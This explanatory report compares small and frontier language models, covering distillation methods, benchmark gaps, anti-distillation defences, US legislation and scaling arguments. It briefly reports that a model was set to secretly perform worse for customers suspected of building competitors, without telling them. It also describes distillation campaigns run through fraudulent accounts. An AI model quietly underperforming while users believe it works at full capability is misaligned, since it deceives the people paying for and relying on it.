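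*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, found that model size and how often a topic appears in the training data together account for about 60% of the variation in results. A model that is too small for a topic produces references that look real but do not exist. A small model may therefore be most misleading on subjects where its user cannot check the answer.

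A model can use a small share of its parameters at a time and still hold most of the knowledge of an ordinary model of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts lost only about a quarter of its capacity, although it used less than a tenth of its parameters for each token. Li's results agree: the total number of parameters predicted a model's knowledge much better than the active number. Qwen4-35B-A3B should therefore know about as much as an ordinary model of 35 billion parameters, even though it runs at the speed of a much smaller one.

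Alibaba added parameters for short runs of tokens, which TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* calls n-gram embeddings. These could be an efficient way to give a small model more knowledge, but Li's comparison ends six months before the model came out, so it doesn't cover the model.

### Long documents and long tasks

Processing long documents takes memory as well as skill. At Epoch AI's rate of 7 GB per 8,000 tokens, a 256,000-token document, the longest Qwen3.8-27B accepts, would need a cache of more than 200 GB. Newer models avoid this by not comparing every token in full with every other token. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts over a million tokens, and TrustList attributes its smaller cache to this kind of design.

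A model that accepts a long document may still fail to find things in it. Mozilla reports that, in a test with several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Both are large models, so the result doesn't show how size affects this ability.

Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The real difference is smaller because good agents notice and correct some of their mistakes. Still, a small model that is nearly as good at each step can be much worse at finishing the job. The drop in small models' scores when Artificial Analysis moved to long projects is consistent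 with this.

### Whether search can replace memory

If skills can be compressed into a small model and facts can't, developers could leave the facts out. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the name "cognitive core" for a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge in exchange for skill. It would run on everyone's own computer and look up facts when it needed them. On this view, Li's 24-point difference between a small and a very large model matters little, because Li asked the models to answer from memory.

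A cognitive core has to detect when it lacks information, search for it, and judge what it finds. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang and Brorsson, 2026) tested whether small models can do this, using 27 open models with between 270 million and about 10 billion parameters. The models were given 20 sets of financial tasks, such as answering questions, summarising reports and predicting bankruptcies. Each model worked alone, then as an agent with a calculator, Wikipedia and web search, and then as a team of copies in which a supervisor passed work to specialists.

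| | Model alone | With tools | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality compared with the model alone | 0 | +4.85 | +0.36 |
| Tasks that produced a valid answer | 99.67% | 79.92% | 72.01% |
| Tokens per task | 2,356 | 8,040 | 14,618 |
| Seconds per task | 12.4 | 23.3 | 22.8 |

Tools improved the answers, especially in question answering, summaries and credit scoring. But with tools, one task in five produced no usable answer, often because the search results and the model's own notes exceeded the amount of text it could read. Tools also more than tripled the number of tokens. Each token took less energy, but multiplying energy per token by the number of tokens gives about 8 joules per task with tools and 4 without.

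On simpler tasks, such as picking out names or judging whether a text was positive, the models often did better answering directly than working as agents. The smallest, Google's Gemma 3 270M, failed to run as an agent on most tasks. Wang and Brorsson recommend falling back on the model's direct answer whenever the agent gets stuck.

The study is a harsh test of the cognitive core. Most of its models date from 2023 to 2025, before developers routinely trained small models to use tools, and one of them is Llama 2. Wang and Brorsson also limited the models to five rounds of searching and calculating. A current model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba tuned for long agentic tasks, would probably fail less often, but it is more than three times the size of the largest model they tested and would not fit on a phone. They tested no large models, so the study also cannot show how much of the gap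 between small and large models the tools closed.

General models can use the same search engines, so tools do not give a small model an advantage over them. Tools might still bring a small model close enough to a general one on questions with a short, findable answer. They help less on work that requires broad background, such as spotting that a contract clause is unusual, because a model that has never encountered the usual clause may not search for it.

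Web search is also unavailable to some of the people who most need a small model. A farmer without a signal cannot search the web, and a law firm that keeps its files on site may not want to send out queries that reveal what a case is about. Both could search documents stored on their own machines instead. English Wikipedia has about 4.5 billion words by Allen-Zhu and Li's count, or 27 GB at six characters a word. That is too much for any phone's working memory, but it would fit in the storage of most new phones.

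## Distillation: how large models improve small ones

A small model that looks up facts still needs the skill to use them. Developers often supply that skill through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher is usually a large general model, so small models are often trained with the help of the same large models they compete with.

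Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who trained a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. Most people now use the term to mean training on a stronger model's written answers. In a newer method, the student writes and the teacher grades each token. Who can use each method depends on how much access to the teacher it requires.

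### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries, and the software then picks one. In the original form of distillation, the student and the teacher read the same text, and training adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. At each point in the text, training tries to reduce

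loss = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x) ÷ q(x)],

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and each city's name is one token. The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and everything else 2%. If the student gives them 60%, 35% and 5%, its loss is

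0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.35) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.23.

Training raises the student's probability for Canberra and lowers the one for Sydney, but not to zero, so the student also learns that Sydney is the most likely wrong answer. Hinton and colleagues thought these small probabilities contained much of what the teacher had learned. They raised the temperature of both models during training, which flattens the probabilities and gives the small ones more effect on what the student learns.

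This method needs the teacher's probabilities at every point in the text, which in practice means having its weights. According to Interconnects, paid interfaces do not expose enough information for this. The two models also need the same vocabulary, or the developer has to convert one vocabulary into the other. The method therefore suits companies that own both models, and people with an open-weight teacher and a machine large enough to run it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions an extreme version, in which Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training. The students saw as much text as the teacher, which an outsider could hardly arrange.

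### Training on the teacher's answers

A simpler method is to collect questions, have the teacher answer them, and fine-tune the student on the answers as if a person had written them. The loss for each token is then −ln q(x), where x is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the student in the example has a loss of −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.51, and it learns nothing about the probability the teacher gave to "Sydney".

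If the teacher answered the same question thousands of times, it would write "Sydney" in about 8% of the answers. Training the student on all those answers would push it towards the same probabilities as the original method. Each answer is only one sample from the teacher's probabilities, so training on answers takes more text to teach the same thing.

Anyone with an account on a paid interface could train a smaller model on the text it returns, although the terms of service may forbid it. Researchers also call this text synthetic data, and Interconnects describes training on it as arguably the most useful method for improving models from day to day. Much of this work is harmless, such as using a strong model to clean up existing data. The results are also unpredictable, because answers from some teacher models make a student model worse for reasons that are hard to identify.

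A student model often learns more from how a reasoning model works through a problem than from its answer. Open models show their full reasoning, but OpenAI and Anthropic hide theirs. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports a test in which Anthropic trained students on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8. The student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, while the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI also found full reasoning more effective than summaries when it trained students on coding and defensive security.

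Both companies were explaining why they protect their models' reasoning, so they had an interest in the result. The student that saw only summaries still solved nearly three-quarters of the problems. But without a reported score for the student before this training, it is unclear how much of that it learned from Claude.

### Having the teacher grade each token

When a student trained only on the teacher's text generates text on its own, it will eventually write something the teacher would not have written, and it has had no practice at continuing from there.

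On-policy distillation gets round this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then reads it and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The student's penalty for a token x is

penalty = ln q(x) − ln p(x),

and training makes tokens with high penalties less likely. If the student wrote "Sydney" in the earlier example, the penalty would be ln(0.35 ÷ 0.08) ≈ 1.48. For "Canberra" it would be ln(0.60 ÷ 0.90) ≈ −0.41, which is a reward. In a long answer, the largest penalties fall where the reasoning went wrong.

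Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on a teacher's written answers brought the model to 55.0% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. From there, reinforcement learning, in which the model learned by trial and error, raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of graphics processor time. On-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. This is one model from one company, but a tenfold saving in computing time gives developers with a suitable teacher good reason to try on-policy distillation.

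The teacher has to score text that another model wrote. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can do this easily, but closed services generally do not offer it. A developer using a paid interface can instead have the teacher mark the whole answer against a list of criteria, then train the student on the marks. This gives the student much less to learn from, because a single mark does not show which step was wrong.

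| Method | What the student learns from | What it needs from the teacher | Possible through a paid interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible token | Its weights, in practice | No |
| Written answers | Text the teacher wrote | Its answers, preferably with the full working | Yes, but usually without the full working |
| Grading each token | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | Its weights, in practice | Generally not |
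| Marking whole answers | One or a few marks per answer | Its judgement of a text | Yes |

### What DeepSeek's students kept

When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models that it had trained on R1's work. They make a useful test of size, because the teacher was the same each time. Epoch AI lists their scores on AIME, on MATH, a set of easier competition problems, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond:

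| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the largest student, which has 32 billion. The two look close in size in the first column because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the students use all of theirs.

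Cutting the size from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowered performance only slightly. The AIME scores differ by about 3 points, less than one question on a test of 30. The losses are much larger below 14 billion. On GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, R1 scores 46.5 points above chance and the smallest student only 8.8. The smallest student still does well on MATH, though it makes six times as many errors as R1.

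DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which may have helped their MATH scores and hurt their science scores. The table therefore reflects differences in earlier training as well as size.

DeepSeek gave the students 800,000 written examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek's own paper describes plain fine-tuning on these examples, contrary to an Epoch AI note that says the students had access to R1's full probabilities. The table is therefore better evidence about what students learn from text than from probabilities.

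DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to reason by trial and error, without a teacher. It scored 47% on AIME and 55% on GPQA, while the student of the same size that learned from R1 scored 72.6% and 62.1%. Much of what R1's students could do therefore came from R1, not just from reasoning training in general.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a broader study of size by Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple, compared distillation with ordinary training across many pairs of teachers and students. When a teacher already existed, distillation produced a better student for the same computation, up to an amount of computation that rose with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training was better. If the developer also had to train the teacher and wanted only one student, it was generally better to use all the computation to train the student directly. Distillation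 is more attractive when one teacher can train many students.

### How much computation it saves

Epoch AI asks whether distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. This matters in practice because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models would have needed to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less for the same MATH scores. Epoch AI distrusts both figures because they are so far apart, and suspects that they reflect the particular tests used. It therefore looked for small models that kept around 95% of a larger model's performance across a wide range of tasks.

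Two examples give a rough idea of how much distillation can help. Olmo 3, an open model from the American institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it could have cut the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. The speed of OpenAI's "mini" models suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Even so, people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

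One example measures training text and the other measures parameters, so neither measures computation directly. The preference figure may also overstate the small model's ability, because many everyday questions are easy enough for both models. Epoch AI concludes, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computation needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

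The amount of teaching material is small by industry standards. Generating 4 billion tokens would cost about $8,400 with Mistral's large open model, at $2.10 per million output tokens, and $160,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, at $40 per million. A developer would also have to write the questions, throw out the bad answers and run the training, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a large model from scratch.

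### Where distillation stops working

Epoch AI names four limits on distillation, of which size is the most important for small models. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. R1's 7-billion-parameter student is about 96 times smaller than R1 by total parameters, which makes it close to a test of this. It scored within 5 points of its teacher on MATH but more than 20 points behind on the other two tests.

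Distillation can also produce models that do well on particular tests but less well in general. OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts than its larger ones, which fits the earlier evidence that facts, unlike skills, take many parameters to store.

A company can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers, as Anthropic does with Model 2 and Mythos. Developers without access can then use only weaker models as teachers.

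Finally, students still need to train on their own attempts. Reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. Interconnects explains that most of the computation in this training goes to the model's own attempts, which another model's attempts cannot replace. On-policy distillation eases this limit, as Alibaba's tenfold saving suggests, but it requires a teacher whose weights the developer has.

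### Why small models need large ones

Wide access to strong general models makes small models better and cheaper to produce, because the general models can generate training text for them. When the price of general models falls, small models become harder to sell, but their training text also becomes cheaper.

Distillation weakens the objection that widely available general models make small open models unnecessary, but does not refute it. If anyone can use a general model, anyone can also train a small model on its answers, as far as the terms of use allow. Lower production costs do not create demand, however, so small models would still need uses for which the general model is not better.

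A general model can improve without small ones, but a small model's developer relies on whoever owns the teacher. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would limit the model's effectiveness for customers who used it to develop competing models, without telling them (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A developer who pays for a teacher's output cannot easily check whether the teacher is performing at full capability.

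Open teachers partly solve this problem. Nobody can withdraw them, their reasoning is visible, and their weights allow all the methods in the table above. But the largest need data-centre equipment, and even the best are weaker than the best closed models. Losing access to a teacher does not affect a student that has already been trained, but the developer needs new teaching material for the next version to keep up.

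A company that makes both large and small models has none of these problems. Alibaba owns Qwen4-Max, so it doesn't need permission to train the small models it gives away with it. Small open models may therefore come to depend on large companies that choose to distil their own models and publish the results.

### Who may use another company's model as a teacher

Closed laboratories generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

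| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main interests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to the laboratory responsible with high confidence. It also says distillation itself is legitimate, and that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests MiniMax placed a high value on distilling from the latest model.

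According to Interconnects, these distillation campaigns varied greatly in importance. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. The other two laboratories may have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar training set for Olmo 3, and that could have improved their models noticeably. But Interconnects does not consider distillation crucial to these companies' success. Their published research shows that they are good at reinforcement learning themselves.

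In July 2026, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). In September, a joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies, including Alibaba, of making distillation the core of their strategy.

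Fedasiuk's view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) is closer to that of Interconnects. Fedasiuk attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not halt it.

The disagreement matters for small models because many of the good ones come from Alibaba. The advisory says that the company used large-scale distillation to improve its Qwen models, but doesn't give the size of the improvement. If the agencies are right, some of the best open models for a home computer got part of their ability from closed American models. Using one of these open models as a teacher would then give less independence from closed models than it seems to.

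Anthropic's main public argument, made in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), is that distilled models approach the frontier without equally strong safeguards and could do serious harm in biology and cybersecurity. A student plausibly would not inherit the safeguards, because many are separate systems that screen requests to the hosted model. But the same argument would apply to any open model that became equally capable without a teacher.

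### The laboratories' defences

By October 2026 Anthropic estimated that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) describes these defences as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, a two-stage system that detects attempts to obtain it, and account bans. Anthropic closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of the start of a distillation campaign.

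Anthropic made the estimate itself, and it covers only Anthropic's platform. The company says it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the defences together, and does not know how long they will work. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of safeguards. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

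Measures against distillation also affect ordinary customers. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains new rules on how they may reuse it in a conversation. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, these rules apply to every API account, and some developers have had to change their software. Anthropic's detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of permitted requests, according to Radar Digital, but since 24 September customers may have to pay for requests that the system blocks.

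O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. An agent's reasoning often contains the first sign that it has gone wrong, and someone who can read it may be able to stop the agent before it does damage. An open model's owner can read everything it writes, which is a reason to prefer one for agents.

The defences also cost the laboratories money. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens. It wants other companies to adopt similar measures, because distillers can otherwise move to a model with weaker protection. They will still be able to do so as long as good open teachers exist, so the defences are more likely to limit students to the level of the best open teacher than to stop distillation.

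### The American bills

The main proposal in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House on 15 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Secretary of State would assess which foreign entities are extracting the abilities of closed American models. The government would publish a list of attackers, who could then face sanctions and trade restrictions.

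The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page on it. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends.

Critics think the bill defines extraction too broadly. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the definition relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can change at any time. The bill might also put firms on the public list largely on the word of the AI companies. Critics want it to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to require a public summary of the evidence, and to protect open-source development and safety research.

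Fedasiuk would also punish fraud rather than restrict distillation itself. A ban would be unenforceable because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. On this view, the government already has the legal powers it needs. However, 何 reports that a White House memorandum describes existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets as inadequate against extraction on this scale.

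A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is milder. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the bill would have NIST, the American standards agency, write voluntary guidance for preventing attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop. Two Representatives released the bill only in late October, so Congress has had little time to act on it.

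### Training on other people's writing

The laboratories that complain about distillation built their own models partly from text used without its authors' agreement. CyberScoop notes that media organisations, artists and other creators are suing American AI companies over this. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency. On 1 September the Justice Department told a court, in the case between OpenAI and the New York Times, that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Later that month the security agencies issued their advisory condemning Chinese companies for training on the output of American models.

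A newspaper publishes its articles for anyone to read or buy, whereas Anthropic says the distillers used fraudulent accounts and broke a contract. If the distillers' wrong was the fraud, as Fedasiuk argues, the government can punish it and still defend training on published text without contradiction.

Klaassen's criticism is harder to answer when officials describe the copying of abilities as theft in itself. A student model that learns from Claude's answers does much the same as Claude did when it learned from books. The writers of those books may have a better legal claim than the laboratories, because American copyright protects work by human authors and may not cover a model's answers. The laboratories therefore have to rely mainly on their contracts.

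For most people who make small models, those contracts matter more than the bills, which target foreign adversaries. A university in Ohio that trained a small model on Claude's answers would breach Anthropic's terms but wouldn't face sanctions. Academics and open-model builders in the United States used to worry about such clauses, but Interconnects reports that the worry had faded by late 2024 and that no company had taken action against a smaller developer.

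## Does the gap between small and frontier models close?

Distillation lets a small model learn much of what a large one can do, but large models keep improving too. Small models will suit a shrinking share of what people want from AI if the gap widens every year, while a narrower gap would weaken the argument that nobody needs them.

### A model in which the gap closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, imagine two developers. One spends the same amount on training every year, and they call its models "meek". The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, roughly as the makers of the largest models did between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

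They start from a scaling law:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀.

The formula L = L₀ + A/C^α relates a model's loss, L, to the number of arithmetic operations in its training, C. The loss is the average of −ln q over a long text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Other researchers fitted the constants A = 1,070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7 to real models. Language is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss of L₀. The rest of the loss, A/C^α, is avoidable, but halving it takes about 90 times as much computation.

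Each year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The effective computation of a developer with a fixed budget therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. A frontier developer also increases its spending by a factor of 3.57 a year, so its effective computation grows by a factor of 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14.

Suppose both begin with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations. Each then has an avoidable loss of 1,070 × (10²⁰)^(−0.155) ≈ 0.85, and after t years the gap between them is

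gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)].

| Years | Frontier developer's spending | Avoidable loss, fixed budget | Avoidable loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, although the frontier developer is spending more and more. By then it has removed most of its avoidable loss and has little left to gain, while the other developer is still improving. The time of the peak comes from setting the slope of the gap to zero:

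t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

The starting budget does not appear in this formula, but the exponent α matters a lot. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years. Changes in the frontier developer's spending matter less, and the curve barely changes even if that spending stops growing after five years.

A gap of 0.20 means that the frontier model typically gives the right token a probability about 22% higher. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human text a perfect judge would need to decide, with 95% confidence, which model predicts it better. The number of tokens is about 2.65 divided by the gap, or 13 when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. A person would need far more text, but the two models converge without becoming identical within a decade.

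### Fixed budgets and fixed sizes

Most people run models instead of training them, so Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who can pay one cent per million tokens. Prices for a given ability had fallen at least ninefold a year, and they infer that this user can run a model nine times as large each year. With the usual training recipe, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computation to train. The user therefore approaches the frontier much faster than the fixed-budget developer, and eventually runs the best model available.

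This version of the argument supports cheap general models as much as small open ones, because the user can spend the cent on either. It also assumes that someone trains a good model at every size and price.

Their data fit the prediction about price better than any prediction about size. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens came very close to the best models overall. When they grouped models by parameter count, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, their theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, but the largest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024.

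A developer with a fixed budget can train a bigger model every year, but a phone with 8 GB of memory holds the same number of parameters until its owner replaces it. Better training has made models of a fixed size much stronger at reasoning, but hardly better at recalling facts. A phone-sized model could therefore stay behind frontier models on obscure facts even if the developer with a fixed budget caught up.

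### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Loss can't fall below L₀, so two developers who both keep improving must end up near the same value. Many other measures of ability have no such limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, identifies which measures converge.

They consider any score P(C) that changes smoothly with computation and never falls as computation rises. A score is "meek" if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

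P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0 as t increases.

A score is "meek" if the difference between two developers' scores eventually vanishes, however much more one of them spends, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every score with an upper bound is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same ceiling.

If a score has no ceiling, the gap between two developers closes only if the score grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the computation each developer uses. (The proof assumes that the score's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.) Suppose the two developers' computation grows by factors of a and b each year. After t years, the logarithms of their computation are roughly t × log a and t × log b, which move further apart every year. The difference between the logarithms of those two values settles at log(log b ÷ log a). For growth factors of 3.92 and 14, this is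 ln(2.64 ÷ 1.37) ≈ 0.66, so a score equal to log log C would have a permanent gap of about that size.

Hardly any useful measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the number of operations. When C rises ten-billion-fold, from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰, log log C rises only from 3.8 to 4.2. In practice, the gap never closes on a measure without a ceiling.

The same two models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Take again two models that make a mistake on 1% and 0.1% of steps, where any mistake ruins the task. On a ten-step task they succeed 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% of the time. The longest task a model finishes with probability q is

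n = log q ÷ log(1 − ε),

where ε is its error rate per step. For tasks they finish half the time, that gives 69 steps for the weaker model and 693 for the stronger. If both then cut their errors tenfold, the results are:

| Error rates per step | Success on ten steps | Gap | Longest task finished half the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.1% | 90% and 99% | 9 points | 69 and 693 steps | 624 steps |
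| 0.1% and 0.01% | 99% and 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 and 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The weaker model has almost caught up on the ten-step score, but the gap is ten times as wide when measured by the length of tasks.

The worked example with the two developers can also be read two ways. After ten years the gap in loss is only 0.09, but the fixed-budget model has seven times the avoidable loss of the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues argue that error rates fall roughly in proportion to avoidable loss. If so, the frontier model would manage tasks about seven times as long, and that ratio would grow by 22% a year.

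They also tried this on data from METR, a research group that measures AI systems by the length of task they can finish, based on how long a skilled person would take. They assumed that the frontier's task length doubles every seven months, and that a fixed-budget model has followed the same path at 55% of the speed since GPT-4 in March 2023. In March 2028, the frontier model would then finish one-hour tasks 96% of the time and the fixed-budget model 69%. By March 2033, the figures would be almost 100% and 97%. Between those dates, the longest task that the frontier model finishes half the time would grow from 37 hours to about 14,000, and the fixed-budget model's would grow from 2.6 hours to 67.

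Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised and do not offer them as forecasts. The frontier is already ahead of the trend, which implies about three hours for February 2026. Mozilla gives about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month.

The same rules apply to the computation a model uses to answer. A model can try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check, and the share of problems it solves rises towards a ceiling as it makes more attempts. A small model could therefore close much of the gap on problems whose answers are easy to check. But extra computation at inference has so far brought sharply diminishing returns in the length of tasks a model can complete.

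### Which measure users care about

Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right more often. For that engineer, the difference between models shrinks as their success rates approach 100%. The other wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible, and will always notice a better model.

Other uses divide in a similar way:

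| Use | What the user wants | Ceiling | The gap over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages, filling in forms, transcribing speech | A higher share correct | 100% | Closes |
| Recognising a disease on a leaf | A higher share correct | 100% | Closes |
| Writing code that a person checks in small pieces | A higher share correct | 100% | Closes |
| Running a long project without supervision | Longer projects | None | Persists or grows |
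| Research in mathematics or science | Harder problems solved | None | Persists or grows |
| Trading, lawsuits, competitive bids | To beat the other side | Depends on the other side | The stronger model keeps its edge |

In the last row, the user's reward depends on how the models rank against each other. A bank gains little from a trading model that is nearly as good as its rival's. Even if both models approach the same limit, the one with more computation is always slightly ahead. Fogelson and colleagues point out that this kind of reward does not fit their framework, which treats each model's ability separately.

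In chess, the value of a more powerful computer depends on the goal. Any cheap smartphone can run a program that beats the world champion, so a more powerful computer adds nothing for someone who wants an opponent stronger than any human, though it still helps someone who enters a tournament for chess programs.

For some uses, the gap between small and frontier models closes only if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose a company handles 1,000 payments a day, and a small model gets 1% of them wrong while a frontier model gets 0.1% wrong. That is 10 mistakes a day for the small model and 1 for the frontier model. If both error rates fall tenfold, the small model makes 1 mistake a day and the frontier model makes one every ten days, and the company may stop caring about the difference. But if it then trusts the better models with 10,000 payments a day, the small model makes 10 mistakes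 a day again and the frontier model makes 1.

People also raise their expectations. Someone who was happy when a model sorted their email may next want it to answer the email, and then to run the project the email is about. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls enormously. Small models can therefore take over more and more old tasks without ever reaching the newest ones.

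### How far behind open models are

Nobody has run the experiment with the two developers, but several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. Most of the leading open models are far too large for a home computer, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on one graphics card were even further behind. The lag measured for open models in general is therefore closer to a minimum for small ones.

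Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combines many benchmarks into one index and measures each day's lag from the last date when the closed frontier was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

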